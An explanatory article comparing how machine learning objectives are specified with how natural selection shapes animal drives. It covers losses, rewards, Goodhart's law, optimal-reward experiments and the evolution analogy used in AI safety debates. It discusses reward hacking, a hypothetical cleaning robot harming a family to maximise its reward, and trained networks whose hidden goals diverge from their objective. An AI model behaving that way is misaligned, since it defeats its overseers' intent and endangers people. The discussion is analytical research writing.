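# Machine learning objectives and the problems natural intelligence evolved to solve

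## How a machine learning problem is set up

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program acquires a skill from data. An engineer defines a number that measures how well the program does a job, and a procedure then adjusts the program in many small steps to improve that number. In conventional programming, a person writes out the rules for the job instead. Chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest Go programs were all made with machine learning.

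Animals and people also learn, but nobody wrote down a number for them to optimize. Natural selection gave them their drives, such as hunger and pain, and much of their starting knowledge. Every day they deal with tasks that nobody has stated exactly, such as bringing up a child or judging whether a stranger means harm. Comparing the two kinds of learner requires first understanding how machine learning problems are set up, because people easily apply words like "objective" and "reward" to animals, and those words do not always fit.

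### Data, models, objective, optimiser

To train a program that looks for tumours in medical scans, engineers start with data, in this case scans that a doctor has labelled "tumour" or "healthy". They then choose a family of candidate models, which are functions that take a scan as input and give a label as output. In a neural network, the function depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and the family is the set of functions the network could compute under all possible settings of them. The objective function is the mathematical quantity that training raises or lowers (engineers call it a loss when training lowers it). The optimiser is the procedure that searches the family for a model that scores well on the objective function.

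The same division applies beyond medical scans. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes every type of learning task as a search through a family of functions for one that minimises an objective. In this account, the main term of the objective carries the feedback from the data or the environment. Engineers usually add a second term, called regularisation, that favours simpler or more robust functions. They need it because data and computing power are limited.

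### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning the optimiser works through labelled examples, and the engineers afterwards check the model on examples it has not met. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input (a scan) and $y_i$ is its correct label. $\theta$ is the list of all the model's parameters, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for $x_i$ with those parameters. The loss on a single example, $\ell$, is a number that is small when the output matches the label. The $\sum$ adds up the losses, $1/n$ turns the total into an average, and $\min_\theta$ means finding the $\theta$ that makes this average lowest. A common choice of $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the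 model gave to the correct label. A probability of 90% then gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

For most networks nobody can calculate the best $\theta$ directly, so the optimiser approaches it in steps. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, writes the standard step as $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g$. Here $g$ is an estimate of the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small constant that sets the size of the step. Subtracting $\alpha g$ moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the optimiser then repeats the step with the next few examples.

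Doctors have already labelled the old scans, so the loss that matters is the loss on next year's patients. Bengio therefore defines the learner's real criterion as the expected error over all the examples the world might produce, each weighted by its probability. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the learner has to use the average error over the training examples instead.

Maier and colleagues trace the resulting shortfall to three sources. The family of models may not contain the best function. The training examples are a finite and often skewed sample of the world. The optimiser usually stops before it has found the best setting, sometimes because engineers halt it on purpose. None of these problems disappears in practice, so a trained model almost surely misses the best possible score even on the objective its makers wrote down. That conclusion is sound, but the miss can be small enough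 for the model to be very useful.

### A worked example: 1,000 scans

Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a tumour. Model A labels every scan healthy, so it makes 10 mistakes and is 99% accurate. Model B finds 9 of the 10 tumours but raises 40 false alarms, so it makes 41 mistakes and is 95.9% accurate. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, A has an average loss of 0.010 and B has 0.041. An optimiser would therefore select A, even though A is useless to the hospital because it finds no tumours.

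The fix is to weight the mistakes differently. If a missed tumour has a weight of 500 and a false alarm has a weight of 1, A's loss is 10 × 500 = 5,000 and B's is 500 + 40 = 540. B now ranks first, and the rest of the method is unchanged. But the weight of 500 doesn't come from the scans. Somebody had to choose it by weighing the harm of a late diagnosis against that of an unnecessary biopsy, and that judgement lies outside the training problem.

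The exact weight given to a missed tumour hardly matters when choosing between A and B, because B is better whenever a missed tumour counts as more than about 4.4 false alarms. It matters a good deal if the hospital also considers a Model C, which finds all ten tumours and raises 600 false alarms. C's total penalty is 600 whatever the weight. If a missed tumour counts as 500 false alarms, B's penalty is 540 and B is better. If it counts as 600, B's penalty is 640 and C is better. Two doctors who agree about every scan can therefore disagree about which model is best, and collecting more scans will not settle the disagreement.

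### Learning from rewards

Many tasks come without correct labels. Nobody can list the right motor command for a walking robot at every instant, but it is easy to see whether the robot has moved forward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of the field for such cases. The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A learner, the agent, interacts with everything outside it, the environment. At time step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a number, the reward $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

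$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1}\right]$$

The index $k$ counts steps into the future, so $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives $k+1$ steps after time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each additional step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the expected value, the average over all the ways events might go if the agent follows $\pi$. The average is needed because both the environment and the policy may involve chance.

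In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) explains that discounting serves two purposes. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. Discounting also favours reaching a reward sooner. With the same $\gamma$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ with steps of a tenth of a second corresponds to an agent that expects to last about two seconds.

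One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. Like the 500 in the hospital example, the −3 reflects somebody's decision, in this case that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The intended goal is what the people who build or use a system want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable quantity that training optimises in its place. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats objective functions in general as proxies for what people want a system to do. Accuracy was such a proxy in the scan example. It was a reasonable first guess at what the hospital wanted, but it ranked the models in the wrong order.

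Small differences in how an objective is defined can change what a system learns. Sutton and Barto pose a puzzle in which a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. The robot doesn't improve, because every escape scores 1 however long it takes, and so the objective doesn't favour faster escapes. A reward of −1 for each step before the escape fixes this. Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take pieces but lose the game. Scoring well on a proxy while failing at the intended goal is called reward hacking.

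Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is the general form of this worry, and is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work about when the law applies. This depends on how often the gap between the proxy score and the intended goal is extreme across all the candidate models. If extreme gaps are rarer than extreme values of the goal, choosing models with ever higher proxy scores keeps helping. If extreme gaps are more common, the top-ranked models are mostly those with a large gap, and further optimisation becomes useless or, in the worst cases, harmful. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, but Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue for this claim without measurements because, as they grant, nobody can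 measure the gap without first having the intended goal in mathematical form.

### Where learning starts

Every learner starts with some prior knowledge, or prior, which is whatever it assumes or can do before it sees the task's data. Part of the prior is an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one, because data alone cannot determine how to generalise to new cases. Deep neural networks, for instance, tend to favour simple patterns. In reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto say that the reward should convey only what the designer wants achieved, and that prior knowledge about how to achieve it should go into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of how good each state is.

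Engineers train large AI models in stages, with each stage building on the one before. In pretraining, the first stage, they fit a model to a large body of data. In post-training, which covers everything after that, they adjust the model with examples, feedback or rewards. Each stage has its own objective, and engineers often add a term that keeps the model close to the version from the previous stage. Maier and colleagues describe the result as a blend of partly conflicting objectives, so it is a simplification to speak of "the objective" of such a system.

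### What the setup takes for granted

The standard setup treats the objective as fixed and as coming from outside the learner. Sutton and Barto count the computation of the reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the robot's own body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. LaCroix argues that machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to define them. But those people may change their minds after training. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list new regulations, updated safety constraints and shifting priorities as reasons why a reward function goes out of date. The assumption of a fixed, external objective fits animals even less well. Fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, is not a training loss. Bengio also observes that survival and reproduction make a poorly defined objective,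 since what helps one animal depends on the others around it, which are changing too.

The setup also assumes that the cases a model handles in use resemble those it was trained on. Bengio's formula assumes that every example is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs. It may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background, because it learned to associate foliage with insects. A system can also change the cases it will handle later, as a recommendation service does when its suggestions alter what users like.

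Engineers can relax this assumption by letting a system keep learning, but most do not. Behdin and colleagues call the usual practice "train-then-fix" and give AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as an example. Their main counterexample is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Its developers collect new data and update the model every one and a half to two hours. The tool came to show 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Such a system keeps up with a changing world, but only with respect to a reward that its engineers chose, and whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is itself a proxy for whether the code is good.

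The setup also lets the learner make mistakes and try again. Reinforcement learning often proceeds in episodes, such as games or trips through a maze, and after each one the environment returns to a starting state however badly the learner did. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, find that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can recover from any error. That assumption fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. It also fails in the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, where an agent has two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information the agent cannot tell them apart, and trying either one permanently determines its reward.

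Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a mentor the agent can ask for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step against the mentor can shrink towards zero while it asks for help less and less often. They assume that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations and that the mentor knows better than the agent what to do. An animal at the edge of a cliff can't reset after a fall either, so its prior knowledge is far more valuable than it would be to a program that can fall a million times.

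Finally, someone has to state the task in full. A Markov decision process, the formal model behind most reinforcement learning, consists of a list of possible states, a list of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. Sutton and Barto ask their readers to do this for driving. The actions might be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning force at the tyres, the driver's muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Each choice gives a different learning problem, and they concede that choosing is "more art than science". In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) would replace the Markov decision process for agents that never stop learning. They would also replace the search for a single best policy, the expected sum of rewards as the main measure of performance, and test environments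 built from episodes. They argue that these conventions support one another, which makes it hard to give up just one.

This setup differs from the situation of an animal or a person in three ways. The first is where the objective comes from. Engineers write a machine's objective, while an animal's grew out of natural selection, with no author. The second is what the learner knows before it starts, and how it came to know it. The third is whether anyone can formalise the task, which means stating it so exactly that a procedure can score any outcome against it. The hospital did this by assigning a penalty of 500 to a missed tumour. It is unclear what a list of penalties for bringing up a child would contain.

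## What natural selection favours and what animals pursue

The engineers in the hospital example could look up the objective they had written, but nobody wrote one for a reed warbler. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, while the bird itself responds to open beaks and begging calls. It feeds whatever begs in its nest, which is usually a good way to leave descendants. Sometimes, though, a cuckoo chick has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, and the warbler works just as hard to feed the cuckoo.

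### Selection across generations, learning within a lifetime

Natural selection works across generations. Gene variants become more common when the bodies and brains they help to build lead their carriers to leave more descendants. Learning happens within a single life. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes evolution as slowly changing an animal's internal reward function, and learning as quickly adjusting the animal's policy to bring more pleasure and less pain.

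Fitness would make a poor teaching signal because it arrives too late. An animal that eats a poisonous berry needs to find out within hours, long before its grandchildren can be counted. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares learning from fitness alone to running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt, a single yes or no covering millions of decisions about hiring, rent and advertising. The essay describes animals as having two nested losses. The outer loss, reproductive fitness, is slow but measures what matters, and it shapes a faster inner loss that may train the wrong behaviour.

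Pain and hunger belong to the inner loss. They are innate drives, signals that make some states good or bad for the animal without any learning. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that learning can make an animal's behaviour more adaptive only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its chances of reproducing. This evaluation mechanism has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

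A drive only had to correlate with fitness in the environments where an animal's ancestors lived. A taste for sugar served people well when most sweet foods were ripe fruit or honey, but it now leads them to soft drinks. Selection can correct this only if people with a weaker taste for sugar leave more descendants over many generations.

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) gave this distinction its best-known wording: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Selection can only leave an animal with adaptations that worked on average in the past, which the animal then uses. It cannot tailor the animal's behaviour to its particular situation today.

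Distinguishing what natural selection favours from what an animal pursues does not confuse how something works with what it is for. A chess program only executes instructions, but it makes sense to say that it is playing to win, because it searches for winning moves even in positions it has never met. A warbler with a cuckoo in its nest keeps feeding the cuckoo rather than searching for ways to have grandchildren.

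Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, insists that natural selection occurs only when differences in design cause some individuals to have more offspring than others. Fitness is also not the number of offspring an individual happens to have. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children, her design was no worse than her sister's.

### The optimal reward

If an animal learns from drives, and selection shapes the drives, it is natural to ask which drives would serve fitness best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a mathematical problem. They start with a learner, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments the learner might be born into, and a fitness function that scores a whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is

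$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions. The history $h$ is the full record of what happens when the learner, using reward function $r$, lives in an environment drawn at random from the range. $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over environments and chance events, and $\arg\max$ selects the $r$ with the highest average fitness. The learner never receives $F$. Throughout its life it tries to increase the total of $r$, and $F$ only determines which $r$ it gets.

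Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. In each lifetime, one corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners change between lifetimes. Eating makes the animal "not hungry" for one step, and each such step adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so it takes about ten steps on average. To eat well over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, the animal has to keep walking back and forth between food and water.

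The animal learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Singh and colleagues then tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| State of the animal | Fitness per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
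| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The top two rows matter most, because the animal is hungry nearly all the time. They have the same fitness but different rewards, so the search had in effect produced an animal that feels thirst. This animal dislikes being thirsty for its own sake, although water contributes nothing directly to its fitness. It did better than any animal whose reward depended only on whether it was hungry. The simplest reward function, which was positive for being fed and zero otherwise, did very badly.

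Performance peaked when the penalty for thirst was 0.04 per step, and only a narrow range of penalties around that value beat having none. In a small-scale example of reward hacking, animals with some of the other reward functions were thirsty much less often but ate too little, because not being thirsty was so rewarding that it kept them from the food.

The result is in tension with Sutton and Barto's advice to keep hints about method out of the reward. A thirst penalty is such a hint, like a reward for taking chess pieces. But Singh and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by measuring the lifetime fitness that different values produced and discarding those that misled the animals, rather than by guessing.

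In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. When the animal opened a closed box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could not gain fitness in that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. That small difference was enough to make it open boxes throughout the foodless half of its life, which would look like play or curiosity to an observer. When food appeared, this animal was ready to get it, whereas one rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes contain food.

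Both experiments are tiny, and Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a list they had drawn up. They also had to write down $F$ first, so the method helps only an engineer who can already state the intended goal well enough to score a whole lifetime of behaviour, and who wants a better reward for the learner. Natural selection needs no written $F$, because animals with worse drives leave fewer descendants.

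### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

Given unlimited time, Q-learning would learn the best policy for whatever reward it receives. An animal that learned this way could be rewarded only for eating and still discover that drinking helps, so it isn't obvious why it should need a drive for water.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute the advantage to the learner's limits. They argue that a learner with limited foresight, memory or understanding of its world can often serve an engineer's goal better by pursuing a different one. They write about an engineer's goals instead of the fitness discussed in the earlier paper, but they note that evolution takes the engineer's place for animals.

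Their first test used a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The engineer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some squares it needs to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A bird with less foresight that is rewarded only for eating can't foresee a meal when the worm is far away, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing things the bird had not recently done in the same place, which made it search systematically. In some cases this helped at least as much as two more steps of foresight. The extra reward made no difference when the bird could look eight or more steps ahead. It also made no difference at zero steps, because a bird that doesn't plan can't use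 any reward.

In the second test the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see the worm until it stood on the same square, and it couldn't remember which corridors it had just found empty. Rewarded only for eating, it ate less than one worm in 100,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 600. With the best reward the search found, which gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, the bird ate about 7,450. A planner that kept track of where it had already looked ate about 11,530.

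A limited learner can do badly even when its reward is accurate. The engineer wanted the bird to eat worms, and a bird rewarded for exactly that did worse than chance. The other tests had similar results. In one, the grid contained a dark room in which the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. When rewarded for eating, it kept walking in and out of the room on the same side. The best reward penalised places where the bird's predictions were often wrong. With that reward, the bird went the long way round and came within about 1% of the best possible score.

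Sorg and colleagues conjecture, without a general proof, that an unlimited learner never needs a reward that differs from the goal. If they are right, animals have drives that differ from fitness partly because they have short lives, small brains and no way to observe their own fitness. With a drive for novelty or a fear of heights, an animal doesn't have to learn that exploring is useful or falling is harmful by counting its surviving descendants.

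### Evolving the evaluation

In these experiments, people wrote the fitness function and ran the search. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had earlier built a simulation with no fitness function. Their creatures live in a grid world with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, and trees to hide in. Birth and death rates result from what the creatures do, not from settings in the program.

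Each creature inherits two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the creature senses and outputs a single number for how good the situation is. Its weights never change during the creature's life, so it acts as a set of innate drives. The action network determines where the creature moves, and its weights change through learning. If a move leads to a situation with a higher evaluation, the creature becomes more likely to repeat it in similar circumstances, and if the evaluation falls, less likely. Nothing guarantees that the evaluations are sensible. A creature whose evaluation network gives the sight of a carnivore a high value will learn to approach carnivores, and will probably leave few offspring as a result.

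Ackley and Littman reported that evolution and learning helped each other. One population survived for a long time before dying out, and they attributed its long survival partly to the Baldwin effect, in which learning guides evolution because creatures that can learn a useful behaviour survive long enough for inborn versions of it to spread.

The original study gave no statistical tests and left out settings needed to repeat it. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and ran each type of creature 4,000 times. They recorded how long the whole population took to die out, and stopped every run at 2,000 steps.

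| Type of creature | Mean survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with a fixed random network | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination of evolution and learning came first, but it beat learning alone by only about 6%. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, the combination led learning alone by 1,277 steps to 1,149. The original claim holds up, but the effect is modest. The cap of 2,000 steps also gave evolution little time to work, and they had to choose some settings that the 1992 paper doesn't mention.

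Evolved rewards can also change when the world does. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), a simulated population began with a reward for a behaviour that harmed it. The population gave up the behaviour because its reward function changed, without intervention, while it was still learning. Animal drives can change too, but slowly, so for a time animals pursue things that no longer help them.

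### Is reward enough?

Singh also made a much bolder claim about reward with Silver, Precup and Sutton in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment can account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. They imagine a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would need perception to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, memory to recall where things are, language to predict future mess from conversation, and enough social skill to persuade children to make less mess. Engineers would not have to set a separate objective for each ability, because all of them help to increase the same reward. Silver and his colleagues suggest that reproductive success may have been the reward that produced natural intelligence.

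Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of every source of mess, including the dishes, the pets and the children. To prevent this, a person would have to add constraints and revise them whenever the family had a new pet or child. The robot can't discover these constraints by trial and error, because it must not kill anyone even once. Part of the intelligence behind the robot's behaviour would therefore come from the person who wrote the constraints.

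This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build the robot, but it doesn't quite answer the hypothesis. A robot that outwits a family in order to remove it is both dangerous and intelligent. Silver and colleagues make a claim about where abilities come from, while Glukhov's example is about whether those abilities serve the intended goal. A single reward could be enough to produce the abilities without ensuring that they serve that goal.

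Glukhov also denies that evolution maximises reproductive success. He notes that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by mass, and that apes and humans usually bear one child at a time, whereas their ancestors had litters. Neither example is convincing, because total mass does not measure fitness, and a mother who raises one child well may have more grandchildren than one who loses most of a litter. He is more convincing when he says that most genetic change has little effect on fitness and that evolution has no overall direction.

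The experiments with limited learners bear on the hypothesis more directly. The bird that couldn't see its worms nearly starved, even though its reward was correct and very simple. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the bird needed a better learning method, and the planner that remembered where it had looked supports that reply, but then the reward is enough only for a learner that is already very capable. In nature, that capability came from hundreds of millions of years of selection, which gave animals many separate drives and a good deal of starting knowledge but never used reproductive success as an individual animal's reward.

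### The argument from contraception

The gap between fitness and drives has become one of the main exhibits in a dispute about AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered what happens when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They used human evolution as an example of an optimiser that produces another optimiser with a different goal. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) rely on the same comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

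1. Natural selection is an optimisation process, and it favoured genes that raised their carriers' fitness.
2. It produced human beings, who make plans and pursue goals of their own.
3. In ancestral environments, people who pursued those goals, such as sex, food and status, tended to have high fitness.
4. People now understand what fitness is, and many of them use contraception anyway. Fitness is therefore not their goal.
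5. So an optimiser can produce something that does well by the optimiser's standard for a long time without adopting that standard as its goal.
6. Training a neural network is also an optimisation process. It favours parameters that score well and doesn't write a goal into the network directly.
7. So a trained network may have goals that differ from its training objective, and the difference may stay hidden until its circumstances change.

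As stated, the argument establishes that a mismatch can arise, but not how often one will or how large it will be. Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises for their far stronger conclusion that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would have goals nobody intended and would kill everyone.

#### Does training resemble evolution?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, disputes step 6. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities grow suddenly while its good behaviour fails to keep up.) Selection acts on genomes, which specify how to build a brain, including its drives and its ways of learning. The brain then learns for decades without further input from selection. Gradient training instead adjusts the learner's own parameters, many thousands of times, in response to what the learner has just done. In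 Pope's view, the natural counterpart of a training run is a human childhood, with drives in place of rewards.

He adds that step 7 is wrong about the human case. People alive today did not learn their goals on the ancestral savannah and then enter the modern world, as step 7 implies. A woman who takes the pill learned what she wants in a world that already had the pill, so her behaviour is not an example of a learner whose goals fail in new surroundings after its training has ended.

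Both points weaken the analogy. Defenders can answer that the argument depends on the optimiser selecting by results, as gradient training also does, and not on how often it gives feedback. Two goals that would lead a network to give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, so no number of updates based on that loss can distinguish between them. More frequent feedback makes the network fit the training cases better, but it doesn't determine what the network will do in cases unlike them. As for childhood, people don't simply pursue their own reward signals either. Most parents would refuse a drug that made them feel their child was safe while the child was in danger. This shows that learned goals can differ from the signal that shaped them, though here in a way most people would welcome.

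The optimal-reward experiments suggest that animals may lack fitness as a goal because pursuing it would have made them less fit. A creature that cannot observe its fitness and has one short life to learn in does better with thirst, fear and curiosity. This is another reason for caution about the analogy, because engineers can compute the loss on every example and so have less need for a proxy. But the loss is itself often only a proxy for the intended goal, as accuracy was for the hospital.

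#### Was fitness ever the target?

Another objection is to step 1. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all of them breed but only half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds leaves four offspring. The pale moths then have an average fitness of 4 and the dark ones 2. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures show how strongly. It would be odd to say she was optimising for fitness. On this view, fitness in nature is also a measure of how strongly a trait is selected for, and selection is for the trait itself.

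The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the trees near factories, which gave dark moths the better camouflage. Pale moths returned when the air became cleaner. By contrast, an engineer who trains an image classifier keeps the definition of a correct label fixed throughout training. Selection can even lower average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks, they shade their neighbours and spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and spend energy on wood that they could have spent on fruit.

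If selection favoured particular traits, contraception seems less like a departure from what it favoured. People desire sex, but many also want children and want to protect those they already have, and they weigh these desires against others, as they did long before modern contraception. The anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy (1984) recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, a Bolivian people who lived by foraging, and 54 of those births ended in infanticide. Farming peoples, whose children can work from an early age, tend to want larger families than foragers do. By this reasoning, people still pursue what selection made them care about, and an AI trained for one consistent purpose might hold to it at least as firmly.

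The comparison with the moth breeder is less helpful than it seems, because she chose paleness first and her moths' fitness followed from that choice. In wild moths, the order is reversed. Dark colour spread because dark moths survived and reproduced better, and it stopped spreading when they no longer did. Throughout these changes, successful traits were still the ones that left more copies. Changing demands are also common in machine learning. A program that learns Go by playing against itself may win with a simple trick early in training but lose with it later, once its opponent has learned the reply. People still describe the program as trained to win, even though the tactics that win have changed.

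The argument also holds if people's desires have not changed, as long as those desires now have different consequences. In many countries they do, since birth rates have fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. It is uncertain whether birth rates will stay this low, because selection should now favour people who want large families, if that wish is partly heritable.

People draw two conclusions from the human case, and much of the disagreement disappears once these are separated. The weaker conclusion is that training an AI to behave well in one setting does not guarantee that it will pursue the same goal in another. Critics of the analogy can accept this, and the warbler feeding a cuckoo is enough to illustrate it. The stronger conclusion is that an AI's goals will by default end up unrecognisably far from what its makers trained it for. Human evolution is weak evidence for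 this because it is a single case, natural selection worked very differently from gradient training, and most people still love their children despite all the changes of the last ten thousand years.

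## How innate drives turn into particular goals

Singh and colleagues rewarded their simulated animal based only on its combination of hunger and thirst. People also care about promotions, debts and what their neighbours think of them. Natural selection can't have favoured a wish for promotion specifically, because for nearly all of human history nobody had an employer. Goals like this must grow out of older drives during a person's life, but neuroscientists do not yet know how.

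### Sutskever's question

Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI, raised the problem in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He finds it easy to imagine how evolution made animals want food that smells good. The nose has sensors for the chemicals we smell, so a genome could contain instructions for connecting those sensors to the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and learning.

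People have no sensor that detects social standing. To judge whether their colleagues respect them, they have to combine glances, tones of voice, past conversations and much else, which takes a large part of the brain. Yet they care about their standing very reliably, even when they have serious emotional problems. Sutskever thinks this desire evolved quickly and fairly recently, but he couldn't see how a genome could make people care about the result of such a complicated computation.

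Sutskever had considered the possibility that, because brain areas are in roughly the same place in everyone, the genome rewards activity at a fixed location that happens to be where the brain works out social standing. He rejected this because when surgeons remove half of a child's brain, the usual areas all end up in the remaining half. Patel pointed out that in people born blind, other senses take over the area that normally handles vision, and he would be surprised if those people did not want others to like them. Sutskever said he knew of no good hypothesis.

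### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. He describes this division in *Two subsystems* (2026), the latest version of an essay from his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Its outputs are useless early in life, and it improves by adjusting its connections through experience, much like a neural network that starts with random parameters.

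The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, forms the steering subsystem. Genes determine most of its wiring. It runs reflexes such as vomiting and goosebumps, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes argues that human and squirrel brains learn by similar methods but receive different signals. A human brainstem might reward gaining status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts.

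Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. His division therefore differs from older theories of a primitive animal brain underneath a modern rational one, which neuroscientists have largely abandoned. He also doesn't assign base urges to one subsystem and noble aims to the other, because he thinks every motivation, including the wish to understand the universe, ultimately depends on the steering subsystem. The balance between the two subsystems has changed more than anything else about them in the human lineage. The telencephalon, which contains the cortex and most of the striatum, makes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans.

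Each subsystem also needs its own senses. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird diving at it, and a mouse that has to learn this by experience will probably die. Mice therefore have an inborn circuit that detects the shape and makes them run. Byrnes argues that this circuit could not use the visual cortex as its detector. The visual cortex learns its patterns from experience, so the genome cannot specify which of its neurons will respond to expanding dark shapes, or whether any will. The mouse needs a second, cruder visual system, and it has one in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain.

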